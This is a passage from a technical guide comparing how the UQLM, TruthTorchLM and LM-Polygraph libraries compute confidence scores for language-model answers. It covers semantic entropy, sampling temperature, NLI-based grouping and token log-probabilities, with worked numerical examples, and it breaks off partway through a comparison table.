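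Gemini's printed response includes a ready-made average, `avg_logprobs`, which can mislead people who write their own code because it looks like the input for length-normalised probability. For the reply "Hello! How can I help you today?", the average is −7.3, or a probability of 0.0007 per token, yet the first token has a probability of almost 1. Such a common greeting is very unlikely to have an average that low, so it is safer to average the log-probabilities of the individual tokens.

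Scores can vary between identical requests even when the log-probabilities are extracted correctly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that the log-probabilities these services return usually differ from one identical request to the next. It also shows that a simple statistical test on them can detect small changes to a model, even with only one output token per request. A team with a fixed threshold could use such a test to find out when a provider has changed the model and the threshold needs checking.

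### The Phoenix integration

Phoenix is a tool from Arize for recording and evaluating a language model's answers. Arize's *UQLM Confidence & Hallucination Risk* describes how to add UQLM scores to those records so that a team can find the answers most in need of review. Its function takes a table of prompts and adds a confidence score and a risk score, which is 1 minus the confidence.

By default, Arize's code compares texts, using UQLM's non-contradiction scorer and five samples. It also has an automatic mode, which switches to minimum token probability if the Python object for the language model has an attribute called `logprobs`. This test is weak because the attribute is a setting, and its presence does not show that the setting is on or that the provider will return any values.

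The two kinds of score go into the same column. In the Sibelius example, non-contradiction could be 0.8 across the five samples, a risk of 0.2, while the minimum token probability of "He composed seven" could be 0.6, a risk of 0.4. With a risk threshold of 0.3, the answer would be flagged only under the second score, so the result depends on which Python class the team used to connect to the model.

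More seriously, the score may belong to a different answer. The token-based branch always generates new responses and scores those, even if the table already contains the answers that users saw. The text-comparison branch does the same unless the table also has sampled responses for each recorded answer. When either branch generates new answers, the function adds their scores to the old table but leaves out the answers themselves. A row could then show the recorded answer "Eight" beside the confidence score of a newly generated "Seven".

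Teams can score past answers by explicitly choosing the text-comparison mode and supplying both the recorded answers and their samples. If they saved the log-probabilities, they can skip the integration and pass them directly to WhiteBoxUQ's `score` method.

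## How sampling settings change the scores

Semantic entropy, exact match and the other methods that compare several answers sample those answers randomly from the model. Their scores depend on the number of answers the library requests, the temperature and the prompt, and can change when a user repeats the run with the same settings.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A token with probability $p$ at a temperature of 1 has a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. Suppose a model answers the Sibelius question with a single token, which at a temperature of 1 is "seven" with probability 0.8 or "eight" with probability 0.2. The probability of "seven" rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and exceeds 0.99 at 0.25. The chance that six responses all agree is then 26% at a temperature of 1, 70% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25, so at 0.25 a sampling method would almost never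 detect the model's uncertainty.

### Defaults in UQLM and TruthTorchLM

| Setting | UQLM, BlackBoxUQ class (May 2026) | TruthTorchLM 0.1.19, package page |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | 5, plus the original | no default listed |
| Temperature of the samples | 1.0 | no default listed |
| Temperature of the original response | set by the user on the chat model | 0.7 in one example, unset in the others |
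| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | the first example adds a request for short, precise answers |
| Maximum length | 2,000 characters, for comparisons only | 100 new tokens in one example, 64 in two others |
| Can replace the original response | yes, by default | no |

The UQLM values come from CVS Health's reference page *uqlm.scorers.black_box.BlackBoxUQ*, which has no version number. CVS Health listed the same sampling temperature and length limit for version 0.2. Users of version 0.6.8 can check their copy with Python's `help(BlackBoxUQ)`.

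The 0.7 in the TruthTorchLM column comes from an example with a local model, where Yaldiz and colleagues set the temperature explicitly, and is not a default. They don't set the temperature in the API example that follows or in the calls for calibration and evaluation. Someone who copies the examples in order would generate answers at 0.7 but might calibrate the scores on answers generated at a different temperature. Each sampling method's defaults are in its class definition, which `help(ttlm.truth_methods.SemanticEntropy)` prints for the installed version.

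In UQLM, `sampling_temperature` applies only to the sampled responses. A user who creates the chat model with a temperature of 0 gets an original response close to the model's most likely answer, and five samples that vary more to compare it with. Researchers often use a similar setup. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) generated the answer to be judged at a temperature of 0.1 and the samples at 1.0. They computed semantic entropy from the samples alone. UQLM also includes the original response, so with five samples it computes semantic entropy from six responses instead of five.

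UQLM's 2,000-character limit restricts what the NLI model reads, so the model can't distinguish two long answers that differ only after the cutoff. The token limits in TruthTorchLM's examples instead stop the generation itself. An answer that needs more than 64 tokens would be cut off before its conclusion, and a correctness judge might then mark it wrong.

The prompt matters most for exact match, which works best when the prompt asks for short answers. UQLM adds its default system prompt only to questions supplied as plain strings, so questions supplied as chat messages have a system prompt only if the user includes one.

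### When UQLM replaces the original response

UQLM's `use_best` option, which can replace the original response, is on by default. CVS Health's *Quickstart Guide* presents it as a way to reduce hallucinations, and it may well do that in a live application. In an evaluation, however, it can change the answer that the correctness judge grades.

Suppose the original response is "Eight" and the five samples are "Seven" four times and "Eight" once. If the original takes the place of the sample that replaces it, the results are:

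| | `use_best` off | `use_best` on |
|---|---|---|
| Returned answer | Eight | Seven |
| Correctness label | wrong | right |
| Exact match | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Semantic negentropy | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Semantic negentropy stays the same, because it treats all six responses alike. Its AUROC can still change, since the score of 0.64 now goes with a correct answer instead of a wrong one.

The option takes effect only if the user requests a scorer that uses the NLI model, such as semantic negentropy or non-contradiction. A user who runs only exact match and cosine similarity gets the original responses. Adding semantic negentropy to the same call can change some of the answers, which can also change the exact-match scores and the model's measured accuracy.

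The code in CVS Health's own demonstration, *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, leaves `use_best` on and then prints an accuracy of 0.36 on 200 GSM8K problems as the model's baseline. It is easy to overlook that this figure measures the answers after any replacements, and the model's first answers could be more or less accurate. Comparing UQLM with another library, or scoring answers that users have already seen, calls for setting `use_best` to false.

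### The same question scored twice

The demonstration also shows how much scores vary by chance. It uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, with instructions to return only the result, and it contains two tables of results that evidently come from separate runs. One problem, about a man who writes letters to his friends, has the correct answer 624:

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Returned answer | 312 | 156 |
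| Samples | 156, 156, 312, 312, 720 | 156, 312, 156, 156, 156 |
| Exact match | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.856 | 0.953 |
| Semantic negentropy | 0.4355 | 0.7485 |

Both answers are wrong, but the second looks far more trustworthy because semantic negentropy depends only on the sizes of the meaning groups. The six responses split into groups of three, two and one in the first table, and into groups of five and one in the second.

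Six responses can split into groups in only 11 ways, so this score has only 11 possible values. The highest is 1.0, for complete agreement, and the next are 0.7485 and 0.64. CVS Health tuned a threshold on the first 100 problems and got 0.75, just above the second-highest value, so an answer passes only if all six responses agree. The model that outputs "seven" 80% of the time would pass in only about one run in four.

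More samples reduce this noise slowly. If each sample matches the original answer with probability $q$, the standard error of the exact-match score with $m$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, the standard error is 0.18 for five samples and 0.10 for 15. Halving it takes four times as many samples. TruthTorchLM's functions for long texts accept a random seed. Fixing the seed can make a local run repeatable, but the score still depends on which responses that seed produces.

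### How many samples are enough

Bouchard and Chauhan used 15 samples per question to make their comparison of scorers robust, and noted that fewer would be enough in practice. Their published AUROC figures for sampling-based scorers therefore come from three times as many samples as UQLM generates by default. In the journal version of their paper, they also varied the number of samples and found that each additional one helped less than the one before.

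Ciosek and colleagues, who work at Spotify, measured the effect for semantic entropy. They generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 questions from four datasets with three models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B. They then estimated the entropy from small subsets of the responses. The table gives the average AUROC across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, calculated from their results:

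| Estimator | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the answers in each group | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian estimator | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The counting method takes each group's share of the samples as its probability. If two samples agree, the estimated entropy is 0, as if the model could never answer differently. Ciosek and colleagues' Bayesian estimator instead begins with a prior belief about how the model's answers are distributed and updates it with each sample. If there are $K$ possible meanings, and $c_j$ of the $N$ samples have meaning $j$, the expected entropy is

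$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, the estimate is 0.46 after two samples that agree, 0.35 after five and 0.25 after ten. The maximum is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

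With two samples per question, this formula alone wouldn't help much with ranking, because all the questions whose samples agree would have the same score. The full estimator separates these questions using the probabilities of the sampled responses. If the model gave the response "Seven" a probability of 0.95, the meaning "seven" must have at least that probability, so little uncertainty can remain. If it gave "Seven" only 0.3, other answers may still be likely. Ciosek and colleagues call this step key to their results. Because it uses the model's probabilities, the estimator is a grey-box method.

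A real question has an unknown number of possible meanings, so they estimated the typical range from 200 questions and tested on the other 800. They also tried an adaptive version that keeps sampling while the variance of the estimate is too high, so that hard questions get more samples than easy ones. (The stopping rule in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, presumably a misprint.)

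On average, the Bayesian estimator needed 59% of the samples that the established estimators needed for the same AUROC. The Oxford group's work on semantic entropy used ten responses per question, so the Bayesian estimator would need about four fewer. With five samples, its advantage over simple counting is small, and on TriviaQA with Mistral it almost disappears (0.691 against 0.688). Neither toolkit's published list of methods includes the estimator, but users who can draw five samples lose little without it.

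### Choosing a temperature

UQLM's default sampling temperature of 1.0 is not best for every model. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested several fixed temperatures with four open-weight models and four question sets. For semantic entropy on TriviaQA, the best temperature was 1.0 with Falcon-7B-Instruct but 0.6 with Falcon-40B. On SVAMP, Falcon-40B did best at 0.3.

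Finding the best temperature for each application takes labelled answers and many extra generations. Cecere and colleagues at Amazon propose giving each sample a different temperature instead. For five samples, they draw without replacement from 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, so every question gets all five temperatures and only their order is random.

They compared this with three alternatives: the fixed temperature that turned out best on the test questions, the one that did best on average with other models and datasets, and one chosen at random. These are some of the AUROC results for semantic entropy:

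| Model and dataset | Best in hindsight | Monte Carlo Temperature | Best on average elsewhere | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.728 |
| Falcon-40B, TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Falcon-40B, SVAMP | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.654 | 0.689 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, BioASQ | 0.773 | 0.739 | 0.773 | 0.721 |

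Across all methods, models and datasets, Monte Carlo Temperature fell short of the best temperature in hindsight by 3.77% on average. The temperature that did best elsewhere fell short by 5.34%, and a random temperature by 5.85%. Monte Carlo Temperature beat the temperature that did best elsewhere in 63% of cases and the random one in 72%.

The evidence is too weak to support Cecere and colleagues' description of their method as statistically on a par with the best temperature. Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two methods perform equally, and with Mistral on TriviaQA the gap is 0.07. However, the true average gap is probably smaller than 3.77%, because the best temperature was picked in hindsight from several noisy results and its score is partly luck. For semantic entropy alone, the method beat the temperature that did best elsewhere in only 7 of 12 combinations. Its main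 benefit seems to be protection against a bad choice of temperature, such as the one that scored 0.654 with Falcon-40B on SVAMP.

UQLM accepts only one sampling temperature per scorer object. To vary it, a user can generate the samples separately, one at each temperature, and pass them to the `score` method.

These methods depend on the provider applying the temperature in the request. If an API fixes it at 1, UQLM's samples are generated as intended, but the user can't lower the temperature of the original response, and Monte Carlo Temperature becomes ordinary sampling. If an API ignores the setting and uses a low value, nearly every answer will score close to 1. A quick test is to ask for a random city 20 times at a low setting and 20 times at a high one. If the replies are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

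### Errors that repeat

In another problem from CVS Health's demonstration, about a girl saving for a wallet, the correct answer is 5. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 25 in all six responses in each table, so exact match, cosine similarity and semantic negentropy were 1.0 both times.

Such errors were common. The precision and recall figures for the 100 test problems imply that 61 of the returned answers were wrong, and that 24 of these were among the 59 answers that passed the threshold for semantic negentropy, which required all six responses to agree in meaning. About two in five of the wrong answers therefore had the highest possible score, 1.0, and no threshold could have separated them from the right answers with the same score.

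More samples would expose some of these errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, six responses all agree in 53% of runs, but 16 responses all agree in only 19%. If it gives that answer every time, the score stays at 1.0 regardless of the number of samples. Raising the temperature may produce other answers, but it also makes the model less consistent on questions it gets right.

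## Comparing sampled answers and computing semantic entropy

After sampling several answers to a question, a library checks which of them agree by comparing their characters, words, embeddings or meanings. A formula then turns the comparisons into a score. TruthTorchLM, UQLM and LM-Polygraph all have a method called semantic entropy, but they don't all calculate it the same way.

### Comparing two answers

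The strictest comparison is exact match. For an original response $y$ and samples $y_1, \dots, y_m$, UQLM computes the share of samples that are identical to the original:

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y = y_j].$$

One extra character can prevent a match. In CVS Health's demonstration with school math problems, the model answered one question with a dollar sign before the number, so a sample without the sign would have counted as a different answer. Users can avoid this by giving UQLM a postprocessor, a function that cleans up each answer before the comparison.

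LM-Polygraph also measures word overlap with the Jaccard similarity. Its code (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.common*) converts both answers to lower case, splits them at spaces and divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both. "He composed seven" and "He composed eight" share two of four distinct words and score 0.5. "Seven" and "Sibelius wrote seven symphonies" share one of four and score 0.25, although they agree.

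Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. UQLM averages the cosines between the original's vector $v$ and the samples' vectors $v_j$, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

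$$\text{cosine score} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(v, v_j)\Big).$$

Cosine scores for short numerical answers cover only a small part of this range. In the demonstration, an original answer of 30 with samples 36, 30, 30, 30 and 30 has an exact-match score of 0.8 and a cosine score of 0.9736. Since the four identical samples each have a cosine of 1, this implies a raw cosine of about 0.74 between "30" and "36". Other rows imply 0.53 for "156" and "312" and 0.50 for "312" and "720". Even if all five samples differed from the original answer, the cosine score would still be around 0.75. A threshold of 0.6 could work for exact match but would accept practically every answer here if applied to the cosine score.

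BERTScore compares tokens. It represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and finds the closest token in the other answer. If the two answers have token vectors $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{t}'$, the average over the first answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{t}|}\sum_{a \in \mathbf{t}} \max_{b \in \mathbf{t}'} a \cdot b.$$

Swapping the answers gives $R$, and the similarity is the harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$, which UQLM averages over the samples. Like word overlap, BERTScore can be high for answers that contradict each other. If "He" and "composed" match perfectly in "He composed seven" and "He composed eight", and the two numbers have a similarity of 0.8, the BERTScore is 0.93. UQLM computes this score only on request.

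An NLI model can detect such a contradiction directly, and UQLM uses its probabilities in two scores. If $c(a,b)$ is the probability that text $a$ contradicts text $b$, and $e(a,b)$ the probability that $a$ entails $b$, then

$$\text{non-contradiction} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{c(y,y_j)+c(y_j,y)}{2},$$

$$\text{entailment probability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{e(y,y_j)+e(y_j,y)}{2}.$$

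CVS Health's *Entailment Probability* explains that averaging over both directions is necessary because entailment is not symmetric. "Seven, the last in 1924" entails "Seven", but not the reverse. With invented but realistic numbers, this pair might have entailment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 and contradiction probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, giving a non-contradiction score of 0.98 and an entailment score of 0.525. Answers that vary in detail look much less reliable under the entailment score because it treats a neutral pair as disagreement, while non-contradiction treats it as agreement.

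### Default models, the question and long answers

| Setting | TruthTorchLM 0.1.19 | UQLM | LM-Polygraph's semantic entropy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | `microsoft/deberta-large-mnli` in an example | `microsoft/deberta-large-mnli` | set elsewhere in the library |
| Embedding model | none listed | `all-MiniLM-L6-v2` | not used |
| Question joined to the answer | not listed | yes in WhiteBoxUQ's semantic entropy and semantic density; no such setting listed for BlackBoxUQ | set elsewhere in the library |
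| Cut-off for NLI comparisons | none listed | 2,000 characters | set elsewhere in the library |

The NLI model in the table is a Microsoft language model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. Its training data resembles one-sentence answers more than bare numbers or long paragraphs. In their example for long texts, Yaldiz and colleagues load the model explicitly and pass it to TruthTorchLM, so users can substitute another. UQLM users can change the model with `nli_model_name`.

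Users can also change the embedding model in UQLM. Before version 0.5.4, the library added the prefix "sentence-transformers/" to the model's name, which ruled out models from other publishers. According to CVS Health's release notes, users now give the full name and can choose, for example, a model made for code.

Joining the question to the answer matters most when answers are short. "Seven" entails "Sibelius wrote seven symphonies" when it follows the question "How many symphonies did Jean Sibelius compose?", but not on its own, because it could refer to anything. But a long question adds the same text to both sides of the comparison, which may make it harder for the NLI model to distinguish two different short answers.

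UQLM's two classes for computing semantic entropy could therefore group the same answers differently. CVS Health's *uqlm.white_box.sampled_logprobs.SampledLogprobsScorer* lists a setting, `prompts_in_nli`, that adds the question to the NLI input by default. The reference page for BlackBoxUQ lists no such setting, although the underlying *uqlm.nli.cluster.SemanticClusterer* can accept a prompt. Anyone comparing the text-only and token-probability versions should check whether both include the question before attributing a difference to the token probabilities.

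The cut-off of 2,000 characters, about 330 English words, is meant to keep the NLI model from running out of memory. WhiteBoxUQ has had it only since version 0.4.4, released in December 2025, so grey-box scores for longer answers may differ between earlier and later versions.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Computing semantic entropy requires grouping answers by meaning, but an NLI model compares only two answers at a time. A strict rule groups two answers only if each entails the other. A loose rule might require entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither. CVS Health describes UQLM as using the strict rule, mutual entailment.

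Consider three answers to the Sibelius question:

- A: "Seven"
- B: "Seven, the last in 1924"
- C: "Seven, the last in 1926"

B and C each entail A, but A entails neither of them, and B and C contradict each other. The strict rule produces three groups. The result of the loose rule can depend on the order of the answers if the program compares each new answer with only the first member of each group:

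| Rule | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A / B / C | 1.099 |
| Loose, starting with A | A, B, C | 0 |
| Loose, starting with B | B, A / C | 0.637 |

Starting with A puts two contradictory dates in one group. Starting with B separates them.

The rule can also change which of two questions looks more uncertain. Suppose another question gets the answers "Seven", "Seven" and "Eight", which have an entropy of 0.637 under either rule. This question looks more certain than the Sibelius question under the strict rule, but less certain under the loose rule starting with A. The strict rule exaggerates the disagreement if only the number of symphonies matters, but an application that also needs the date should treat B and C as different answers.

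Comparing answers also takes time. Six answers form 15 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 30 runs of the NLI model. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group usually takes fewer runs. If the answers are 30, 36, 30, 30, 30 and 30, this method needs five comparisons, or ten runs. OATML notes that comparison scales poorly with the number of samples, but considers about five samples enough.

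### Scores from groups and similarities

The number of groups is already a measure of uncertainty, and TruthTorchLM lists it as NumSemanticSetUncertainty. UQLM turns it into a confidence score. In CVS Health's *Semantic Sets Confidence*, the score is 1 if all answers form one group and 0 if every answer is in a group of its own. For $n$ answers, including the original, and $G$ groups, a linear scale between these limits is

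$$\frac{n - G}{n - 1}.$$

Six answers that form two groups score 0.8, whether they split five and one or three and three. Version 0.5.8, released in March 2026, corrected the bounds of this score, so values from earlier versions may not be comparable.

Other methods avoid fixed groups by using a matrix $W$ in which $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$. TruthTorchLM takes three of these methods from the paper *Generating with Confidence*: matrix degree, the sum of eigenvalues and eccentricity.

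The degree of an answer is its total similarity to all $n$ answers, itself included, $d_i = w_{i1} + \cdots + w_{in}$. Dividing by $n$ gives a confidence score for that answer. The uncertainty of the whole set is the average dissimilarity:

$$U_{\text{degree}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

For the eigenvalue score, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the degrees and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ the eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian $L$:

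$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{eigenvalue}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

If the similarity is 1 between answers in the same group and 0 between answers in different groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and $U_{\text{eigenvalue}}$ equals the number of groups. With fractional similarities, $U_{\text{eigenvalue}}$ is a continuous version of that count.

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues of $L$ to place each answer in a low-dimensional space, where similar answers lie close together. An answer's distance from the average position measures how unusual it is, and the square root of the sum of the squared distances measures the uncertainty of the set. In the example of 30 and 36, again with similarities of 0 or 1, each 30 lies 0.18 from the average and the 36 lies 0.91 away.

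TruthTorchLM lists separate confidence and uncertainty versions of both degree and eccentricity. The confidence version scores a particular answer, while the uncertainty version describes the whole set of sampled answers, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives.

With similarities of only 0 and 1, the uncertainty measures respond differently to the same change in the answers:

| Measure | Five answers against one | Three against three |
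|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvalue score | 2 | 2 |
| Eccentricity of the set | 1 | 1 |
| Degree uncertainty | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Counted semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Each of the first three measures gives the same score to a lone outlier as to an even split. In practice, the similarities from an NLI model are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the eigenvalue score and eccentricity are more informative than this table suggests.

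Kernel language entropy combines similarity with entropy. It needs a matrix $K$ that has no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal adds up to 1. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, the uncertainty score is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i \log \mu_i,$$

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. The simplest choice is $K = W/n$. With similarities of 0 and 1, its nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, so the result is ordinary semantic entropy, 0.451 for groups of five and one. If the lone answer has a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the entropy drops to 0.363. A vague answer therefore adds less uncertainty than a contradictory one, a distinction that fixed groups can't make. The published method builds $K$ from a graph with further settings, so a toolkit's scores will differ from these figures.

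UQLM's semantic density, from a 2024 paper by Qiu and colleagues, scores the original response against samples weighted by their probabilities. If sample $j$ has probability $P_j$, and the NLI model gives probabilities $c_j$ for contradiction and $n_j$ for neutrality between it and the original, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_j P_j\,(1 - c_j - \tfrac{1}{2}n_j)}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

A neutral sample counts as half, which is between its weights under non-contradiction and the entailment probability. Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "36" a probability of 0.3. If four samples are 30 and one is 36, the semantic density is $2.4/2.7 = 0.89$. This is higher than the exact-match score of 0.8 because 36 is less probable than 30.

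Two more of UQLM's scorers use the same numbers. Monte Carlo sequence probability averages the probabilities of the samples, which gives 0.54. CoCoA multiplies the original answer's probability by the cosine score, which gives $0.6 \times 0.9736 = 0.58$. Because the cosine score of a short number rarely falls below 0.75, CoCoA ranks such answers mostly by the original's probability and much less by the samples.

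### Semantic entropy by counting

The counted version of semantic entropy needs only the text. If group $g$ contains a share $q_g$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{g} q_g \log q_g.$$

With the original response included, as in UQLM, the answers 30, 36, 30, 30, 30 and 30 form groups of five and one, so

$$H = -\tfrac{5}{6}\log\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{1}{6}\log\tfrac{1}{6} = 0.4506.$$

For its negentropy score, UQLM divides this by the largest possible entropy, which is $\log 6$ for six answers that all differ, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is therefore

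$$1 - \frac{0.4506}{\log 6} = 0.7485,$$

which is the value in CVS Health's demonstration. However, the formula on the same page divides by $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of samples. With $m = 5$, it would give 0.7200. It would also give a score of −0.11 when all six answers differ, although the page puts the range at 0 to 1. CVS Health's *Normalized Semantic Negentropy*, a newer definition, has the correct divisor, $\log(m+1)$. The error is in the older documentation, not in the printed scores, but anyone who reimplements the method from that formula will get slightly lower numbers.

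The number of samples also affects the scale. Ten answers of 30 and two of 36 have the same proportions and entropy, 0.4506, but UQLM would divide by $\log 12$ and return 0.82, so a threshold chosen with five samples will not have the same meaning with eleven.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* uses only the samples, not the original response. In the example, the samples form groups of four and one, and the counting option gives an entropy of 0.5004. The code returns this number without rescaling, and higher values mean more uncertainty.

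This choice has a much larger effect when the original response is the outlier:

| Original and samples | Exact match | Entropy with the original | Entropy of the samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30; 36, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0.8 | 0.4506 | 0.5004 |
| 36; 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 0.4506 | 0 |

In the second row, no sample supports the answer the user received, 36, yet the entropy of the samples alone is 0, the lowest possible. This correctly reflects that the model nearly always answers 30, but it doesn't measure whether the samples agree with 36. Including the original answer helps only a little, because entropy still can't identify which answer differs from the rest. Exact match and non-contradiction can, because they compare every sample with the original.

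### Semantic entropy with token probabilities

The other version of semantic entropy weights each group by the probability of its answers. CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy* shows both versions for GPT-4.1-mini on multiple-choice questions. For one question, seven of the eleven answers are E and four are A. Counting the answers gives an entropy of 0.6555 and a score of 0.7266, while weighting by token probabilities gives 0.6690 and 0.7210. Both scores are consistent with dividing the entropy by $\log 11$, although the formula on this page also uses $\log m$, which would be $\log 10$ here.

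UQLM's documentation is ambiguous about the weighting itself. CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)* defines a group's probability as an average over the probabilities of its responses, but the list of steps on the same page describes a sum. If the average is taken within each group, the two calculations can produce very different scores. Take the original and five samples from before, with probabilities of 0.6 for "30" and 0.3 for "36":

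| Calculation | Weight of 30 | Weight of 36 | Entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.451 | 0.749 |
| Sum of probabilities | 3.0/3.3 | 0.3/3.3 | 0.305 | 0.830 |
| Average within each group | 0.6/0.9 | 0.3/0.9 | 0.637 | 0.645 |

Here the weights add up to 1. They evidently do in UQLM too, since the entropy it prints is exactly 0 when all eleven answers agree.

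The sum counts probability twice. If a model gives "30" twice the probability of "36", it will already produce "30" about twice as often. Multiplying each answer's sample count by its probability turns the two-to-one ratio into about four to one, so the model looks more certain than it is. The average avoids this but ignores how often each answer appeared.

LM-Polygraph uses sums by default and doesn't make them add up to 1. If $S_{g(j)}$ is the sum of the probabilities in the group that contains sample $j$, the score for $K$ samples is

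$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log S_{g(j)}.$$

In the example, the group of four 30s has a sum of 2.4 and the group with the 36 has 0.3. The score is

$$-\frac{4\log 2.4 + \log 0.3}{5} = -0.46.$$

A true entropy of discrete groups can't be negative. The score is negative here because the code adds the probability of "30" once for each copy. If `use_unique_responses` is true, the code adds the probability of each distinct text only once, so the sums become 0.6 and 0.3 and the score rises to 0.65. With the counting option, the same five samples score 0.50.

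The `entropy_estimation` setting in the same code is riskier. It offers "mean", the default, and "direct". The direct calculation should add $-q_g \log q_g$ once per group, but the code adds it once per sample, so a group of three counts three times. With the counting option, a split of three against two then scores 1.65, while five completely different answers score 1.61, which makes the answers with no agreement look slightly more certain. The default is safer unless the installed version calculates this differently.

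Length normalisation also changes the weights. LM-Polygraph's class uses the probability of the whole answer, which becomes very small for long texts. If five different sentences all mean "seven" and each has a probability of 0.001, they form one group, so the entropy computed from counts is 0. But LM-Polygraph's default score is $-\log 0.005 = 5.3$, because the exact wording was hard to predict.

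UQLM normalises for length by default, which can create the opposite problem. Suppose the model gives the one-token answer "Seven" a probability of 0.6, and an eight-token sentence that says "eight" a probability of 0.05. Length normalisation raises the sentence's probability to 0.69, so it outweighs the much more likely answer. With `length_normalize` set to false, "Seven" would outweigh the sentence by twelve to one. CVS Health recommends normalisation when the user expects longer responses. When one-word answers are mixed with full sentences, a prompt that keeps the format consistent works better than either setting.

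In version 0.2 of CVS Health's UQLM, the *uqlm.scorers.entropy.SemanticEntropy* class had no listed setting for length normalisation. Version 0.4.0 fixed a log-probability bug in this class. Token-weighted results from older versions therefore need recalculating before they are compared with newer ones.

TruthTorchLM's SemanticEntropy also uses token probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues credit the method to the Oxford group's 2023 paper. CVS Health also cites the 2024 paper, which weights samples differently, so the two libraries may not use the same formula. TruthTorchLM also has to reverse the sign of the entropy to get a truth value. A simple reversal would turn an entropy of 0.50 into −0.50, and the highest possible truth value would be 0 when entropy is computed by counting the answers in each group.

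The table compares the versions:

| | TruthTorchLM | UQLM, BlackBoxUQ | UQLM, WhiteBoxUQ | LM-Polygraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a group | token probabilities | number of answers | token probabilities | token probabilities, or number of answers on request |
| Length normalisation | not listed on the package page | not needed | on by default | none |
| Original response included | not listed on the package page | yes | yes | no |
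| Rescaled to 0–1 | only after calibration | yes | yes | no |
| Higher score means | more likely to be right | more likely to be right | more likely to be right | more uncertain |

### Which differences change AUROC

Only differences that can reorder the answers affect AUROC:

| Difference | Can it change the order? |
|---|---|
| Dividing entropy by $\log m$ or $\log(m+1)$, with the same $m$ for every question | no |
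| Subtracting the uncertainty from 1 or reversing its sign | no, once higher means more confident |
| Rescaling cosine similarity from −1 to 1 into 0 to 1 | no |
| Dividing by $\log(m+1)$ when some questions have fewer samples | yes |
| Including the original response | yes |
| Counting answers or weighting them by probability | yes |
| Normalising for length, or counting repeated texts once | yes |
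| Changing the NLI model, the grouping rule, the cut-off or the use of the question | yes |

The first three differences still matter when AUROC isn't the metric. The example answer scores 0.7485 in UQLM and 0.7200 in code that uses the $\log m$ formula, so a team that moves a threshold of 0.73 from UQLM to that code would reject an answer that UQLM accepts. Rescaling also affects ensembles. Cosine scores for short numbers range from about 0.75 to 1, while exact-match scores can range from 0 to 1, so exact match has far more influence on the ranking in an equally weighted average.

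Samples can be missing for some questions if API calls fail. The UQLM score is 0.7485 when one answer out of six differs from the rest, but 0.59 when one out of four does. Some of that drop is reasonable because the differing answer makes up a larger share, and the rest comes from the smaller divisor. Recording the number of samples for each question makes such cases easy to find.

### How much the comparison matters in practice

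CVS Health's demonstration compares three scorers on the same 100 test answers, 39 of which were right. The precision and recall figures imply these counts for each scorer:

| Scorer | Threshold | Accepted | Right among accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic negentropy | 0.75 | 59 | 35 | 0.714 |
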